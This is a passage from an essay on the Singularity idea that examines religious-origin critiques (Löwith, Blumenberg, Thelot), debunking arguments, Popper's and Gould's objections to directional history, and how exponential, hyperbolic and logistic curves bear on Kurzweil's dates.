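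Krüger also warns against making much of the similarity between Kurzweil's offer of immortality to everyone and the religion he grew up in. Kurzweil was raised a Unitarian, and in 1803 American Universalists, whose church later joined with the Unitarians, declared that God would finally restore the whole human family to happiness. Krüger points out that other advocates of the Singularity reach the same conclusion as Kurzweil. He is less careful elsewhere. He says that he is not assessing whether the Singularity is feasible, yet he also calls it "a cultural rather than a technological idea". A history of the idea can show that it is cultural, but he would have had to examine the technology to show that it isn't also technological.

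### Löwith and Blumenberg on progress

Karl Löwith argued in *Meaning in History* (1949) that the modern belief in progress is Christian hope in secular form, so tracing the Singularity to the Enlightenment would not have persuaded him that its roots were secular. The Greeks had seen history as a cycle of growth and decline. Jews and Christians replaced the cycle with a single history that runs from the creation to a final judgment. Eighteenth-century philosophers removed God from this history but still expected fulfilment in the future. Löwith's example, in the paper *The Theological Implications of the Philosophy of History*, is Voltaire, who replaced divine providence with human will and reason.

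Another German philosopher, Hans Blumenberg, replied in 1966 with a long defence of modern thought, translated into English as *The Legitimacy of the Modern Age* (Blumenberg, 1983). He treats talk of "secularized" ideas as an accusation of theft, modelled on the seizure of church property. Anyone who makes the accusation should be able to identify the stolen goods and show that the church rightfully owned them and that someone took them without its consent.

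Blumenberg thought the idea of progress could not be identified as a secular form of Christian belief about the end of the world. Christians expected the end to break into history from outside, whereas believers in progress expect something already going on at every moment to continue. By the time the idea of progress appeared, Christians also regarded the last days with more dread than hope, so it is hard to see how their expectation could have turned into a belief in progress. Blumenberg traced the idea instead to astronomy and the arts. Astronomers had found that their results improved as observations accumulated over periods longer than a lifetime, and in the seventeenth century writers and artists began to deny that the ancients had set a permanent standard. From such experiences people came to think that knowledge could go on improving, and they later extended the thought to society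 as a whole.

That account explains a modest belief that progress is possible, but many philosophers believed that progress was inevitable. Blumenberg explained this stronger belief by what he called reoccupation. Christianity had taught Europeans to expect an answer to what history as a whole means. When they gave up the Christian answer, they still felt obliged to answer the question, so they stretched the modest idea of progress into a new answer.

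In *Contested Modernity*, a study of the dispute between Löwith and Blumenberg, Griffioen (2020) reads Löwith as criticising modern thought for falling short of both pure faith and pure reason. In this reading, Löwith's criticism doesn't fully depend on where the idea of progress came from. Readers often take him to have argued that modern ideas are illegitimate because they have a religious origin, but Griffioen says that Blumenberg attacked a straw man when he criticised that argument. A critic who wants to dismiss the Singularity because of its religious origin therefore can't simply cite Löwith. Griffioen also quotes Jürgen Habermas's remark that similar patterns in two traditions don't prove that modern ideas of progress depend on the validity of religious ones.

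Löwith's account fits Kurzweil well, since Kurzweil describes a single history of the universe with its fulfilment still to come. By Blumenberg's test, however, the Singularity is not a Christian ending in secular form, because engineers are supposed to bring it about by continuing what they already do, without anything entering history from outside.

Blumenberg's idea of reoccupation is more useful because it separates two things that Kurzweil combines: the modest claim that computers have been improving and may come to outdo people at everything, including designing computers, and the sequence of six epochs, which explains what the whole history of the universe has been leading up to. Data on computer chips could support the modest claim but not establish what the universe is for. A reader can therefore reject the six epochs and still have to decide whether machines will outdo people. Even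 less would have to be removed from Good's argument, because it concerns only what would follow from building an ultraintelligent machine, not the purpose of history.

### From origin to dismissal

Ruby Thelot's *The AI Apocalypse* (Social Science Research Council, 2026) is a recent example of how critics dismiss forecasts because they resemble religious stories. Thelot finds six steps in stories about the end of the world: a spoiled present, a prophecy, a time of suffering, a threat to humanity's survival, a rescue, and a utopia. Thelot then finds the same steps in talk about AI, where people lose their jobs in the time of suffering, a misaligned superintelligence threatens everyone, and the researcher who solves alignment comes to the rescue. From these similarities, Thelot infers that policymakers need not worry much about the warnings, which are mainly interesting for the "repressed ancient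 anxieties" they reveal.

With the missing steps filled in, the argument looks like this:

1. Warnings about superintelligence have the same structure as religious stories about the end of the world.
2. People told those stories because they were anxious, and not because they had evidence about the future.
3. Warnings with the same structure probably have the same cause.
4. Policymakers should give less weight to warnings that have this cause.
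5. So policymakers should give less weight to warnings about superintelligence.

Thelot argues for the first premise at length, but makes the Christian and AI stories match partly by combining the views of people who disagree. The ideas of a spoiled present and a utopia come from optimists such as Kurzweil, while the threat to survival comes mainly from pessimists. Thelot also writes that both stories treat the cataclysm as inevitable and as necessary for paradise. But Yudkowsky and Soares want governments to prevent the cataclysm, and they expect no paradise after it.

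For the second premise, Thelot mentions a Wikipedia list of more than 200 public predictions of the end of the world. The list does show that people often make such predictions on bad grounds. But unlike an ordinary track record, it can only contain failures, because nobody would be alive to record a correct prediction of everyone's death.

The third premise is the weakest, and one of Thelot's own examples counts against it. To show how a secular story can include a rescue, Thelot imagines scientists who work out at the last second how to divert an asteroid. That story has the right structure, but astronomers worry about asteroids because they have seen them through telescopes and found the craters left by earlier ones.

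The fourth premise risks the genetic fallacy, which is judging a claim true or false by its origin. In 1931 Georges Lemaître, a Belgian physicist and Catholic priest, proposed that the universe had begun as a single "primeval atom". Some physicists disliked the idea partly because it sounded like the Book of Genesis. In the 1960s, however, radio astronomers detected the faint radiation that a hot early universe would have left behind. Neither the resemblance to Genesis nor Lemaître's religion had any bearing on whether that radiation existed.

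Critics can use the same reasoning against almost any warning. Griffioen quotes the Dutch populist politician Thierry Baudet, who attacked concern about climate change as a "secularized" belief in the Flood. Both do involve rising water and human guilt. But anyone who accepts Thelot's argument and rejects Baudet's has to explain the difference, and the natural explanation is that climate scientists have measurements. On that explanation, the evidence decides whether a forecast is credible, and its resemblance to a religious story is irrelevant.

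Thelot's better argument, later in the essay, is about who would benefit from a superintelligence. Facial recognition already misidentifies Black and brown faces, and hiring software excludes disabled applicants, so we can reasonably doubt that the makers of a superintelligence would share its benefits fairly. This objection doesn't depend on where the forecast came from. It is also in tension with Thelot's earlier conclusion, because who gets saved by a superintelligence is an urgent question only if there is some chance of one.

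### What a debunking argument can show

An argument from a belief's origins can be sound. Once we know that a thermometer is stuck at 20 degrees, its reading gives us no reason to think the room is at 20 degrees, because it would show the same number in a freezer. The room may still be at that temperature. Similarly, a belief has no support if its cause would have produced it whether or not it was true. Philosophers call this kind of reasoning a debunking argument.

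Applied to the Singularity, the argument is that people believe in it because the story appeals to them, and that the story would appeal just as much if no Singularity were coming. Their belief would then be no evidence that it is coming. This is stronger than the genetic fallacy because its conclusion is only that believers' say-so is weak evidence, not that the forecast is false.

How little evidence an assertion provides depends on how much the story affects what people say. If we give each of 1,000 claims a 10 percent chance of being true, we expect 100 to be true and 900 false. An expert who asserts 90 percent of the true claims and 10 percent of the false ones will assert 90 of each. Half of the expert's assertions are therefore true, so the expert's assertion of a claim raises its probability from 10 to 50 percent.

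Now suppose the claims make an appealing story, and the expert asserts 60 percent of the false ones. The expert then makes 540 false assertions and the same 90 true ones. Only 90 in 630 are true, so the expert's word raises the probability that a claim is true from 10 percent to just 14 percent.

If the expert asserted false claims as often as true ones, the assertion would leave the probability at 10 percent, where it started. So the story's appeal can at most cancel the testimony's effect on the probability. To lower the probability below 10 percent, a critic needs a separate reason to think the claim is false.

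The appeal of the story also has no effect on evidence that doesn't come from the expert. For example, a laboratory test might come out positive nine times as often when the claim is true as when it is false. The table shows the probability after the expert's testimony alone, and after both the testimony and a positive test.

| How often the expert asserts a false claim | After the testimony | After the test too |
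|---|---|---|
| 10% (no effect from the story) | 50% | 90% |
| 60% (an appealing story) | 14% | 60% |
| 90% (testimony worthless) | 10% | 50% |

The test multiplies the odds by nine in every row, so the final figures differ only because the testimony set different starting odds. For the Singularity, such a test might measure whether each improvement that machines make to AI leads to more than one further improvement of the same size. A believer's enthusiasm can't change the result unless the believer also chooses which measurements to publish.

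The calculation assumes figures that nobody has established. How far stories sway forecasters is an empirical question, and the answer may differ from one forecaster to another. Krüger reports that Marvin Minsky, who taught Kurzweil, became more cautious as he aged, as did Moravec, and that in their latest estimates neither expected superhuman AI before 2050. Kurzweil did not become more cautious, and a debunker can say that Minsky was responding to slow progress and Kurzweil to the story. But Kurzweil's constancy alone doesn't prove that he is ignoring the evidence, because a forecaster who thinks events are on schedule has no reason to change his dates.

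Agreement among believers needs similar care. If a hundred researchers have all heard the same appealing story, their agreement may be little better evidence than the opinion of one of them. The argument applies to sceptics too. Someone who dismisses every prediction of catastrophe because earlier ones failed would have dismissed this one whether or not it was true, so their doubt is not evidence about machines.

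Even a successful debunking may not let Thelot draw a conclusion about policy. A 10 percent chance of human extinction would deserve a minister's time, even if the same chance of a harmless event might not. To show that the warnings matter less for policy, a critic would have to argue that the probability of extinction is very low, and the origin of the story can't establish that.

### The case of nuclear war

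The best way to test whether a forecast can be dismissed for resembling a religious story is to consider a danger that fits the same pattern and is known to be possible, such as nuclear war. Noble himself called his chapter on atomic weapons "Armageddon" and placed it two chapters before the one on AI. Barnes thought the chapter mainly showed that Robert Oppenheimer, who led the laboratory that designed the first atomic bomb, used religious imagery.

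All six of Thelot's steps are easy to find in the warnings of the 1950s. The world was divided and heavily armed, scientists prophesied disaster, and people expected terrible suffering and perhaps the end of humanity unless statesmen stepped in. Bertrand Russell and Albert Einstein even offered a utopia in their 1955 manifesto, telling readers that they could choose "a new Paradise" or risk "universal death". In 1962 Good added a rescue by machine, suggesting that Russian and American ultraintelligent machines might merge into a single world government and guarantee peace.

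By 1955, atomic bombs had destroyed Hiroshima and Nagasaki, and both superpowers had tested far larger weapons. Nuclear war was physically possible, however biblical it sounded. A policymaker who applied Thelot's reasoning would have concluded that warnings of it expressed ancient anxieties and so mattered less. They may well have expressed such anxieties, but that pattern alone cannot justify dismissing a warning.

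A critic can reply that the bombs existed in 1955, while no superintelligence exists now. This is a good reason to demand more evidence from people who warn about AI than from people who warned about the bomb. But the critic is then comparing the evidence for the two dangers and no longer needs the resemblance to religion.

The nuclear case also gives the critics some support. Von Neumann had helped build the bomb and knew as well as anyone what it could do. He was right that the danger was real, but he expected a calamity almost immediately, and it did not come.

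## Whether history has a direction and a destination

Critics who accuse Kurzweil of teleology say that he explains the past by the end he thinks it is heading towards. Someone who had never heard of Christianity could make the same mistake, so the charge doesn't depend on where the idea of the Singularity came from. But people who say that history has a direction may mean any of four things, and only one of them is teleology in the strict sense.

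Suppose a town has grown every year for fifty years. That growth is a trend, and if it happened because a car factory keeps hiring, the factory is the mechanism that sustains it. Someone might go further and claim that the town will inevitably reach a million people, whatever anyone does. Someone else might claim that the town's purpose is to become a city of a million, and that its founders, railway and factory all served that end, which explains earlier events by a later one.

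None of these claims follows from the one before, though it is easy to slide from each to the next. A trend can be a run of luck, and a mechanism can stop, as it would if the factory closed. Even an inevitable outcome need not be a purpose. The sun will swell into a red giant in several billion years, but nobody thinks that is its purpose.

### From physics to a universe that "wakes up"

Kurzweil's six epochs involve all four claims at some point. He says the epochs progress by a single rule, with each using the information-processing methods of the previous one to create the next.

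| Epoch | What happens | What Kurzweil claims |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Physics and chemistry | Atoms form and join into molecules | A trend, with a hint of purpose |
| 2. Biology | Molecules copy themselves, and DNA keeps a record of what worked | A trend and a mechanism |
| 3. Brains | Animals take in and process information during their own lives | A trend and a mechanism |
| 4. Technology | People make tools that store and process information | A trend and a mechanism |
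| 5. Merger | People join their minds to their machines | A forecast with a mechanism, sometimes inevitable and sometimes not |
| 6. The universe "wakes up" | Intelligence spreads from Earth and turns matter into computers | An inevitable outcome, in the language of purpose |

The rule can't explain the first epoch, because nothing came before it. Instead, Kurzweil marvels at how well the laws of physics suit the growth of complexity. In his 2005 book, he mentions that some people see a divine hand in this, while others appeal to the anthropic principle, which holds that people could only be around to ask in a universe where they could evolve. Nearly twenty years later, in *The Singularity is Nearer*, he credits the force that holds atomic nuclei together to "Whoever" designed the rules of the universe, with the word in inverted commas. This hints at a purpose without asserting one. His evidence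 wouldn't support such a claim, because it shows only that the laws of physics allow intelligent life, not that producing it is their purpose.

In epochs two to four, Kurzweil describes the past and gives it ordinary causes. Animals with better brains left more descendants, and people with brains and thumbs made tools. He adds that the most advanced mammals gained about one cubic inch of brain every hundred thousand years, while computers in 2005 were doubling their capacity roughly every year. A reader could accept nearly all of this and still expect no Singularity. The astrophysicist Chaisson (2012) describes his earlier book as a strictly scientific account of how complex systems, including people and their machines, arose over nearly fourteen billion years. Such an account needs a trend and a mechanism, and it can stop at the present day.

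Kurzweil writes that evolution "creates a capability and then uses that capability to evolve the next stage". Taken literally, this would mean that evolution planned ahead and invented DNA in order to produce brains. The wording is harmless as shorthand for natural selection, but it hides the fact that one of his epochs need not lead to the next. Life went on for billions of years without brains, and plants and bacteria still have none.

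Kurzweil's fifth epoch lies in the future. He says a machine that passes the Turing test will bring us into it, and that in the 2030s people will start connecting their brains to computers in the cloud. He gives causes for this forecast and makes it conditional, warning that if people fail to meet the scientific, ethical and political challenges, "our very survival is in question".

Kurzweil attaches no such condition to the sixth epoch, in which intelligence spreads through space and turns ordinary matter into "computronium", his word for matter arranged to compute as densely as possible. He is unsure how long this will take, since that depends on whether anything can get around the speed of light, but he calls the result "the ultimate destiny of the Singularity and of the universe". "Destiny" might mean only that it will happen, but in 2024 Kurzweil wrote that humanity's chapter in the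 larger tale of the universe is "ultimately about our transition from animals with biological brains to transcendent beings". That is teleology, or very close to it, because it implies that a medieval farmer's life was ultimately about something that would happen centuries after his death.

### Popper on trends and laws

The philosopher Karl Popper spent much of his career attacking historicism, his name for the belief that history follows laws that let us predict its future. His main target was Marxism. In *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957) he argued that historicists confuse trends with laws. A law, such as the law of gravity, holds wherever its conditions are met, whereas a trend is a fact about one stretch of time, and its persistence depends on "certain specific initial conditions" (quoted on the website Farnam Street). Popper argued that historicists forget these conditions and so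 believe in "absolute trends". His example was population growth, which can continue for centuries and then change within a decade.

Jordan (1963), following Popper, explains in *Philosophy and Ideology* that forecasts from trends are unreliable because we rarely know all the conditions a trend depends on. Even if we have found some of them, we can't be certain that we have found them all, so we can't say how long the trend will last. The further ahead we forecast, the more likely it is that something relevant will have changed.

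Popper also thought that the history of life could not have a law, because it has happened only once, as far as we know, and nobody can test a general law on a single case. He wrote that we could not predict that a caterpillar would turn into a butterfly by watching just that one, however carefully. According to the Marxist writer Novack, in *Understanding History*, Popper told a congress in 1948 that "there exists no law of evolution", for plants, animals or people.

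This directly contradicts Kurzweil, who writes that exponential growth is a feature of any evolutionary process, with technology as a primary example. In a video for Big Think, he calls the law of accelerating returns "the force that's behind" the Singularity. To test a claim about any evolutionary process, we would need several of them. Kurzweil has biology and technology, but he also insists that technology continues the same process as biology, so it can't independently confirm the law. Lanier had already objected to the talk of forces in his manifesto, where he wrote that evolution is a principle we can discern in events and, unlike electromagnetism, is not a force that directs them.

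In his reply to Lanier, Kurzweil addresses the conditions under which trends continue. He accepts that every particular technology levels off. Vacuum tubes, for example, stopped shrinking because smaller ones could not hold a vacuum. But as a technology nears its limits, he argues, engineers come under more pressure to find a replacement, and in this case they found the transistor. Other trends do end. Dinosaurs stopped getting bigger, he argues, because a larger body does not always help an animal, whereas cheaper computing always helps its buyer. He thinks transport has stopped improving quickly because people now meet many of the same needs by phone and computer.

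In Popper's terms, this turns an absolute trend into an explained one, which is an improvement. It also shows that the trend continues only if buyers want more computing, someone can pay for the research, and there is a better design for engineers to find. Pressure to find a better design doesn't guarantee that one exists. The example of transport also counts against him, because it shows that an exponential trend can end when people's needs change, even if the technology could still improve.

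Popper had a second argument, which Mises Wire sets out in three steps. The growth of knowledge influences the course of history. We can't predict by rational methods how knowledge will grow, because if we knew today what we will discover tomorrow, we would have discovered it already. Therefore we can't predict the course of history.

Kurzweil can avoid some of this by predicting quantities and leaving the discoveries open. Someone in 1950 could have predicted that calculation would get cheaper without foreseeing the integrated circuit. But superhuman machines require particular discoveries, not just cheap calculation. In 2001, Kurzweil said he had a "specific game plan" for these, which was to copy the methods of the human brain region by region, though he did not call it the only route. The systems that impressed him in 2024, such as GPT-4, came mainly from training large networks on enormous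 amounts of text. So he may have been right that progress would be rapid, but he did not foresee how it would happen, which is roughly what Popper would have expected. Vinge, who thought nobody could see past the arrival of superhuman minds, is closer to Popper on this point.

### Gould's walk beside a wall

Even if Popper is right, life may have been climbing towards intelligence, though nothing guarantees that the climb will continue. The American palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould denied that there was a climb. In *Full House* (1996), he argued that life could become more complex without anything pushing it that way.

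Gould asked his readers to imagine a drunk man leaving a bar, with the wall of the bar on one side of him and the gutter on the other. He staggers at random, as often towards the wall as towards the gutter. When he hits the wall, he stays there until he staggers outwards again. If he keeps going long enough, he will end up in the gutter, because the wall limits how far he can go the other way. This happens even though he isn't trying to reach the gutter and his steps don't favour that direction.

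In Gould's comparison, distance from the wall represents complexity, and the wall itself represents the simplest possible living thing, something like a very small bacterium. Life began close to the wall because chemistry could not have produced a complex organism first. From there, species could become more complex but hardly any simpler.

A calculation shows how much effect a wall alone can have. In it, 1,024 lineages start at the wall, at level 0, and each gets a coin toss every round. A lineage moves up one level on heads and down one on tails, unless it is already at the wall, in which case tails leaves it there. The table gives the expected average result.

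| Rounds | Lineages at the wall | Average level | Highest level reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,024 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 512 | 0.75 | 2 |
| 4 | 384 | 1.19 | 4 |
| 10 | 252 | 2.08 | 10 |

The average level and the highest level both keep rising, even though every coin is fair. After ten rounds, only one lineage is expected to be at level 10. If its members could think, they might look back at their ancestors' ten straight steps up and conclude that history had been leading to them. Yet level 0 is still the most common, with about a quarter of the lineages.

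Life roughly fits this pattern. Bacteria came first and are still by far the most numerous organisms, and they live in places that would kill most other life. Kurzweil's chart of evolutionary milestones goes from reptiles to mammals, primates, apes and *Homo sapiens*. It follows only our own lineage and omits others, such as insects.

But a process with a real push towards complexity would also produce a rising record, so the shape alone doesn't prove Gould right. We can test the two explanations by looking at lineages far from the wall. If complexity only diffuses, they should become simpler about as often as they become more complex. Some do become simpler. Tapeworms, for example, have lost their guts. Gould cited the biologist Daniel McShea, who compared the backbones of mammals with those of their ancestors and found no general tendency towards greater complexity. But backbones are only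 one part of the body, and brains might have a different history. Richard Dawkins, reviewing Gould's book, objected that some evolutionary trends do have a push behind them, because predators and prey drive each other to improve.

Kurzweil could accept everything Gould says and still expect superhuman machines. He needs only one lineage to have become clever enough to build computers, and humans did. After that, change is no longer random, because engineers try to make better machines and customers buy them. Gould himself thought that human culture, unlike biological evolution, could move in a direction, because people can pass on what they learn.

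The argument is a stronger objection to the continuity of Kurzweil's history. If biological complexity spread mostly by diffusion while engineers deliberately improve technology, then epochs two to four aren't stages of a single accelerating process. The engineers' purposes are real, but they belong to many people who want faster chips or higher profits. Because these purposes began with people, they can't explain earlier developments such as the evolution of fish.

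### Who measures what is "more evolved"

In his manifesto, Lanier tends to side with Gould, who as he reports it saw humans as one result of a "massive, blind exploration of possible creatures". Lanier admits that such claims and their denials are both very hard to test. Some of his colleagues, such as the computer scientist Danny Hillis, think that people have more of some quality than single cells do, which they have called complexity, organisation or representation, and wonder whether new creatures might one day have even more of it. Lanier replies that if humans are the measure of evolution so far, humans will also have to measure the creatures that are supposed to surpass them. He suggests that the superiority of a new species might not be obvious, because we would look for human qualities in it and judge them about as reliably as we judge the characters of pet dogs.

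Lanier's argument works well against the phrase "more evolved". Bacteria would rank above us by numbers or by length of survival, and we rank ourselves above them because we chose the scale. The argument works less well against a forecast about tasks, because people can check whether a machine has designed a better chip without deciding whether it is a higher form of life. Good defined his ultraintelligent machine by what it could do, so Lanier's argument mostly doesn't apply to it.

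### Kurzweil's answer in 2001

Lanier had written that evolution has always been very slow. Kurzweil replied that evolution speeds up by its nature. By his account, the first steps of life took billions of years, the main animal body plans took tens of millions, and *Homo sapiens* took hundreds of thousands. The first steps of technology took tens of thousands of years, and the World Wide Web took only a few.

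He argues that technology amplifies both our creative and our destructive natures, but considers the progress of evolution good on balance. This progress is the "spiritual direction" he had in mind, a movement towards godlike intelligence and love, though he adds that evolution never makes them infinite. He writes that the story of the century is still unwritten, and that the only inevitable part is that evolution will continue its exponential pace. He ends by saying that our destiny is in our hands, if we count our technology as part of them.

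These statements are more consistent than they look. When Kurzweil says that no story is inevitable, he is denying that the details are fixed. When he says that evolution has a spiritual direction, he is describing a trend and approving of it. Someone can believe that a river flows towards a beautiful sea without thinking that its exact course is fixed or that it was made to reach the sea. Kurzweil never says in the reply that evolution took place in order to produce love, so his claim isn't teleology in the strict sense.

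The claim that evolution moves toward greater love is selective as a description of a trend. Evolution has produced wasps whose young eat caterpillars alive from the inside, as well as animals that love their young. On Gould's account, the most loving animals may have become more loving over time while most living things stayed incapable of love.

Kurzweil is inconsistent in treating the exponential pace of evolution as certain but the course of the twenty-first century as open. Some possible events, such as an engineered plague that kills everybody, would stop that pace. If the pace is certain, such events are impossible and the century's course is already partly fixed. But his warnings about new dangers imply that they are possible, in which case the pace isn't certain.

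Kurzweil could remove the problem by adding the condition that people survive and go on inventing. Followers of Marx have defended him in a similar way. Mises Wire mentions the reply that Marx only pointed to tendencies and never called them inevitable, in which case Popper was wrong to call him a historicist. But Kurzweil's books go further than tendencies. His 2005 book describes his first, from 1989, as presenting a future "headed inevitably" towards machines far more intelligent than people. The 2005 book also has a section on why we are probably alone in the universe. If we are, and if we might destroy ourselves, there may be nobody to wake the universe up, so he can't call its waking a destiny, but at most something he hopes for and thinks possible.

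### An explosion needs no purpose

I. J. Good's argument depends only on a mechanism, the loop in which machines design better machines. It does not require a long past trend, since the loop would work the same way if computers had not improved for a century before someone built the first such machine. It also does not require history to have a purpose, just as explaining a nuclear chain reaction does not require assuming that uranium exists in order to explode.

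The machines or their makers might have goals. A company, for example, might build a machine to start an intelligence explosion. Such a goal belongs to particular people at a particular time, and it comes before the event it helps to cause. The teleology in Kurzweil's history is different, because the last epoch gives the earlier ones their meaning.

Popper's objection to historicism also does not rule out Good's conditional claim. In the 1957 preface to his book, Popper says that his argument still allows predictions "that certain developments will take place under certain conditions" (quoted by the blogger naimisha_forest in *Can we predict the future course of history?*). Good's claim has that form, and a critic can dispute it by examining the mechanism.

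Kurzweil makes this kind of argument too. He imagines a thousand scientists, each a thousand times more intelligent than today's and working a thousand times faster, so that one year would be like a thousand for them. He expects them to use the time to make themselves even more intelligent. This argument does not depend on the book's six epochs, with their account of atoms, DNA and the destiny of the universe.

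The remaining part of Popper's criticism concerns the conditions an intelligence explosion would depend on. A chain reaction stops when its fuel is used up or flies apart. An intelligence explosion would similarly need chips, electricity and a supply of improvements that machines can still find, and Good takes all of these for granted when he writes "unquestionably".

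## What growth curves can and cannot say about a date

Kurzweil gets his dates by extending curves. Whether a curve can supply a date depends partly on its type, and the three types relevant here are easy to confuse because their early stretches look almost the same.

### Exponential, hyperbolic and logistic growth

A quantity grows exponentially if it increases by the same percentage every year. In symbols, dx/dt = kx, where x is the quantity, dx/dt is how fast it is growing, and k is a constant. Its doubling time never changes. Something that doubles every year will be 1,024 times as large after ten years and about a million times as large after twenty, but it will never be infinite.

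In hyperbolic growth, the percentage growth rate rises in proportion to the quantity, so dx/dt = kx². If the quantity starts at x₀, its size at time t is x₀/(1 − kx₀t). The denominator reaches zero when t = 1/(kx₀), and at that date the formula gives infinity.

Suppose a quantity's first doubling takes one year, the next takes half a year, the next a quarter, and so on. The total time approaches two years but never passes it. After ten doublings the quantity is 1,024 times its original size, and infinitely many more doublings have to fit into the remaining 17 hours.

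In *Appendix L*, an online supplement to one of his books, Michael Bess finds a series like this in Kurzweil's claims about progress, where one doubling takes fourteen years and the next takes seven. If the series started in 2000 and went on forever, the doubling times would add up to 28 years, and progress would be infinite in 2028. Kurzweil doesn't draw that conclusion. He estimates twenty thousand years of progress in this century, which is finite.

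Logistic growth starts like exponential growth and then levels off at a ceiling, M. Its equation is dx/dt = rx(1 − x/M), where r is a constant. While x is small, the factor in brackets is close to 1 and growth is nearly exponential, but as x approaches M, the factor approaches zero and growth slows towards zero. People call the result an S-curve because it looks like a stretched letter S on a chart.

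The table shows three quantities that each start at 1 and grow at first by 10 percent a year. The logistic one has a ceiling of 10.

| Years | Exponential | Hyperbolic | Logistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.11 | 1.11 | 1.10 |
| 5 | 1.65 | 2.00 | 1.62 |
| 9 | 2.46 | 10 | 2.32 |
| 9.9 | 2.69 | 100 | 2.50 |
| 20 | 7.39 | no value | 5.06 |
| 50 | 148 | no value | 9.66 |

After a year the three curves differ by less than 1 percent, and real data are rarely accurate enough to tell them apart. The exponential and logistic curves are still close after nine years, although only the logistic curve will level off at 10.

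Only the hyperbola has a mathematical singularity. Kurzweil describes his own curves as exponential, so they don't have one. Kurzweil (2006), in *Response to ‘The Singularity Is Always Near’*, answered that he never meant infinity. He compared the Singularity to the event horizon of a black hole, which outsiders can hardly see past. He also agreed that an exponential curve looks the same everywhere, with no special point where it takes off. When the early internet grew from 10,000 computers to 20,000 in a year, only a few thousand scientists cared. Growth from 10 million to 20 million looked identical on the chart but had far greater consequences.

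That is a fair reply, but it means the date has to come from a level that somebody has reason to think important, not from the shape of the curve. Kurzweil proposes the level needed to simulate all the regions of a human brain, which he estimates at between 10¹⁴ and 10¹⁶ calculations per second, and then asks when computers will reach it.

If computing power doubles every year, a hundredfold error in that estimate of the brain moves the predicted date by less than seven years. An error in the doubling time can move the date much further. A millionfold improvement takes about twenty years if computing power doubles every year, and about forty if it doubles every two years.

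### The population formula that reached infinity in 2026

In 1960 the physicist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues at the University of Illinois, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot, published a formula for world population in the journal *Science*. As Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, recounts, they fitted it to twenty-four estimates running from the time of Christ to 1958. The formula was

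N = 1.79 × 10¹¹ / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

where N is the number of people and t is the year. The bottom of the fraction reaches zero 87 percent of the way through 2026, on Friday 13 November. Because the exponent is so close to 1, this is almost exactly a hyperbola, and each doubling takes about half of the time that is left.

Biologists usually assume that crowding slows a population's growth, as it does with fruit flies in a bottle. Von Foerster and his colleagues argued that people are different because they communicate. A larger population can co-operate better and invent more, which improves living conditions and lets it grow faster still. Their formula was typically off by about 7 percent over nearly two thousand years, and they put the uncertainty in the date at five and a half years either way. They wrote with some humour, predicting that their descendants would be squeezed to death before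 they could starve, but they seriously wanted people to bring the birth rate down.

The table compares the formula with the real population, in billions, at the start of each year.

| Year | Formula | Actual | Yearly growth in the formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 | 1.5% |
| 2000 | 6.9 | 6.1 | 3.7% |
| 2020 | 26.6 | 7.8 | 14% |
| 2026 | 205 | 8.3 | 114% |

The formula did well for a long time. Stuart Umpleby's 1987 paper in *Science* was titled "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule", and Willms reports that the population was still ahead of the formula in 1994. According to the web page *End of the world in 2026?*, the population and the formula diverged around 2000. For 7 October 2026, five weeks before the supposed doomsday, the formula gave about 1.7 trillion people, roughly two hundred times the real number, and predicted that this total would double within nineteen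 days.

The curve was bound to fail by then, since a pregnancy takes nine months. But its good fit did not show when it would fail, and someone checking it in 1990 would have found thirty years of successful prediction.

*End of the world in 2026?* blames the model's lack of any limit on resources. That is a real gap, but it doesn't explain why population growth slowed. World population growth peaked at about 2 percent a year in the 1960s and has since fallen below 1 percent, mainly because people are having fewer children. Birth rates fell early in rich countries with plenty of food. The physicist and forecaster Theodore Modis gives a better explanation in *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen* (2012). He thinks rising living standards gave people things they would rather do than have children. He adds that China's compulsory birth control can't be the main cause because China has only about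 a fifth of the world's people. Demographers would also mention contraception, schooling for girls and the fall in child deaths, which meant parents no longer needed many births to be sure some children would survive.

Von Foerster was partly right about the feedback. More people kept producing more technology and wealth, but parents stopped using the wealth to have larger families. The formula depended on their continuing to do so, and it did not take a shortage to make them stop.

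### A countdown made of milestones

Kurzweil's best-known chart, "Countdown to Singularity", covers a much longer period. Each point is a major event in the history of life or technology, such as the first mammals or the invention of writing. According to the source notes on his website, *Chart Countdown to Singularity*, the horizontal axis shows how long ago the event happened and the vertical axis shows the time until the next event. Both axes are logarithmic, so each step is a factor of ten. The points fall close to a straight line, and the gaps between events shrink from billions of years to decades.

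Someone could produce such a line just by picking one event from a billion years ago, one from 100 million, one from 10 million, and so on down to ten years ago.

| Event (years ago) | Next event (years ago) | Gap (years) |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000,000 | 100,000,000 | 900,000,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 100,000 | 900,000 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 900 |
| 100 | 10 | 90 |

The gap to the next event is always nine tenths of the event's age, so the points lie on a straight line on logarithmic axes. The line comes from choosing one event for each factor of ten in age, not from the events themselves. This choice gives the last thousand years as many events as the period from a billion to a million years ago. A writer choosing events this way in 1800 would have drawn the same line, running towards 1800.

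In Washington Monthly's *The Singularity* (2005), Kevin Drum jokingly extended Kurzweil's line to the present day, found that the Singularity should already be imminent, and complained that a forty-year delay matters a good deal to a man of 46. Kurzweil replied by email that a chart with time on a logarithmic axis cannot be extended this way. He was right, because the present is zero years ago and a logarithmic axis never reaches zero. The line can continue through one year ago, one day ago and one second ago without reaching the present. Kurzweil later wrote that the charts were meant only to show that the pace of major change had accelerated.

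The writer Kevin Kelly took Drum's joke seriously in The Technium's *The Singularity Is Always Near*. He argued that the Singularity is a mirage that moves along with the observer, and that Benjamin Franklin would have seen it coming in 1800. (Franklin had died in 1790, but any of his friends would do.)

This is only true if each generation chooses its own events. If the invented list above were a fixed record, with its dates counted back from 2000, an observer in 1800 would find no events after the year 1000, and so no acceleration towards his own time. A fixed record can therefore show real acceleration. The question is whether Kurzweil's list is such a record or whether people remember recent events better.

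Kurzweil has said that he used lists by many authors, most of whom were not trying to prove anything about acceleration. That answers the charge that he picked the points himself, but not the objection that people remember recent events better, because modern authors all look back from about the same date. A better test would be to compare lists made in different centuries and see whether the events cluster near the date of each list.

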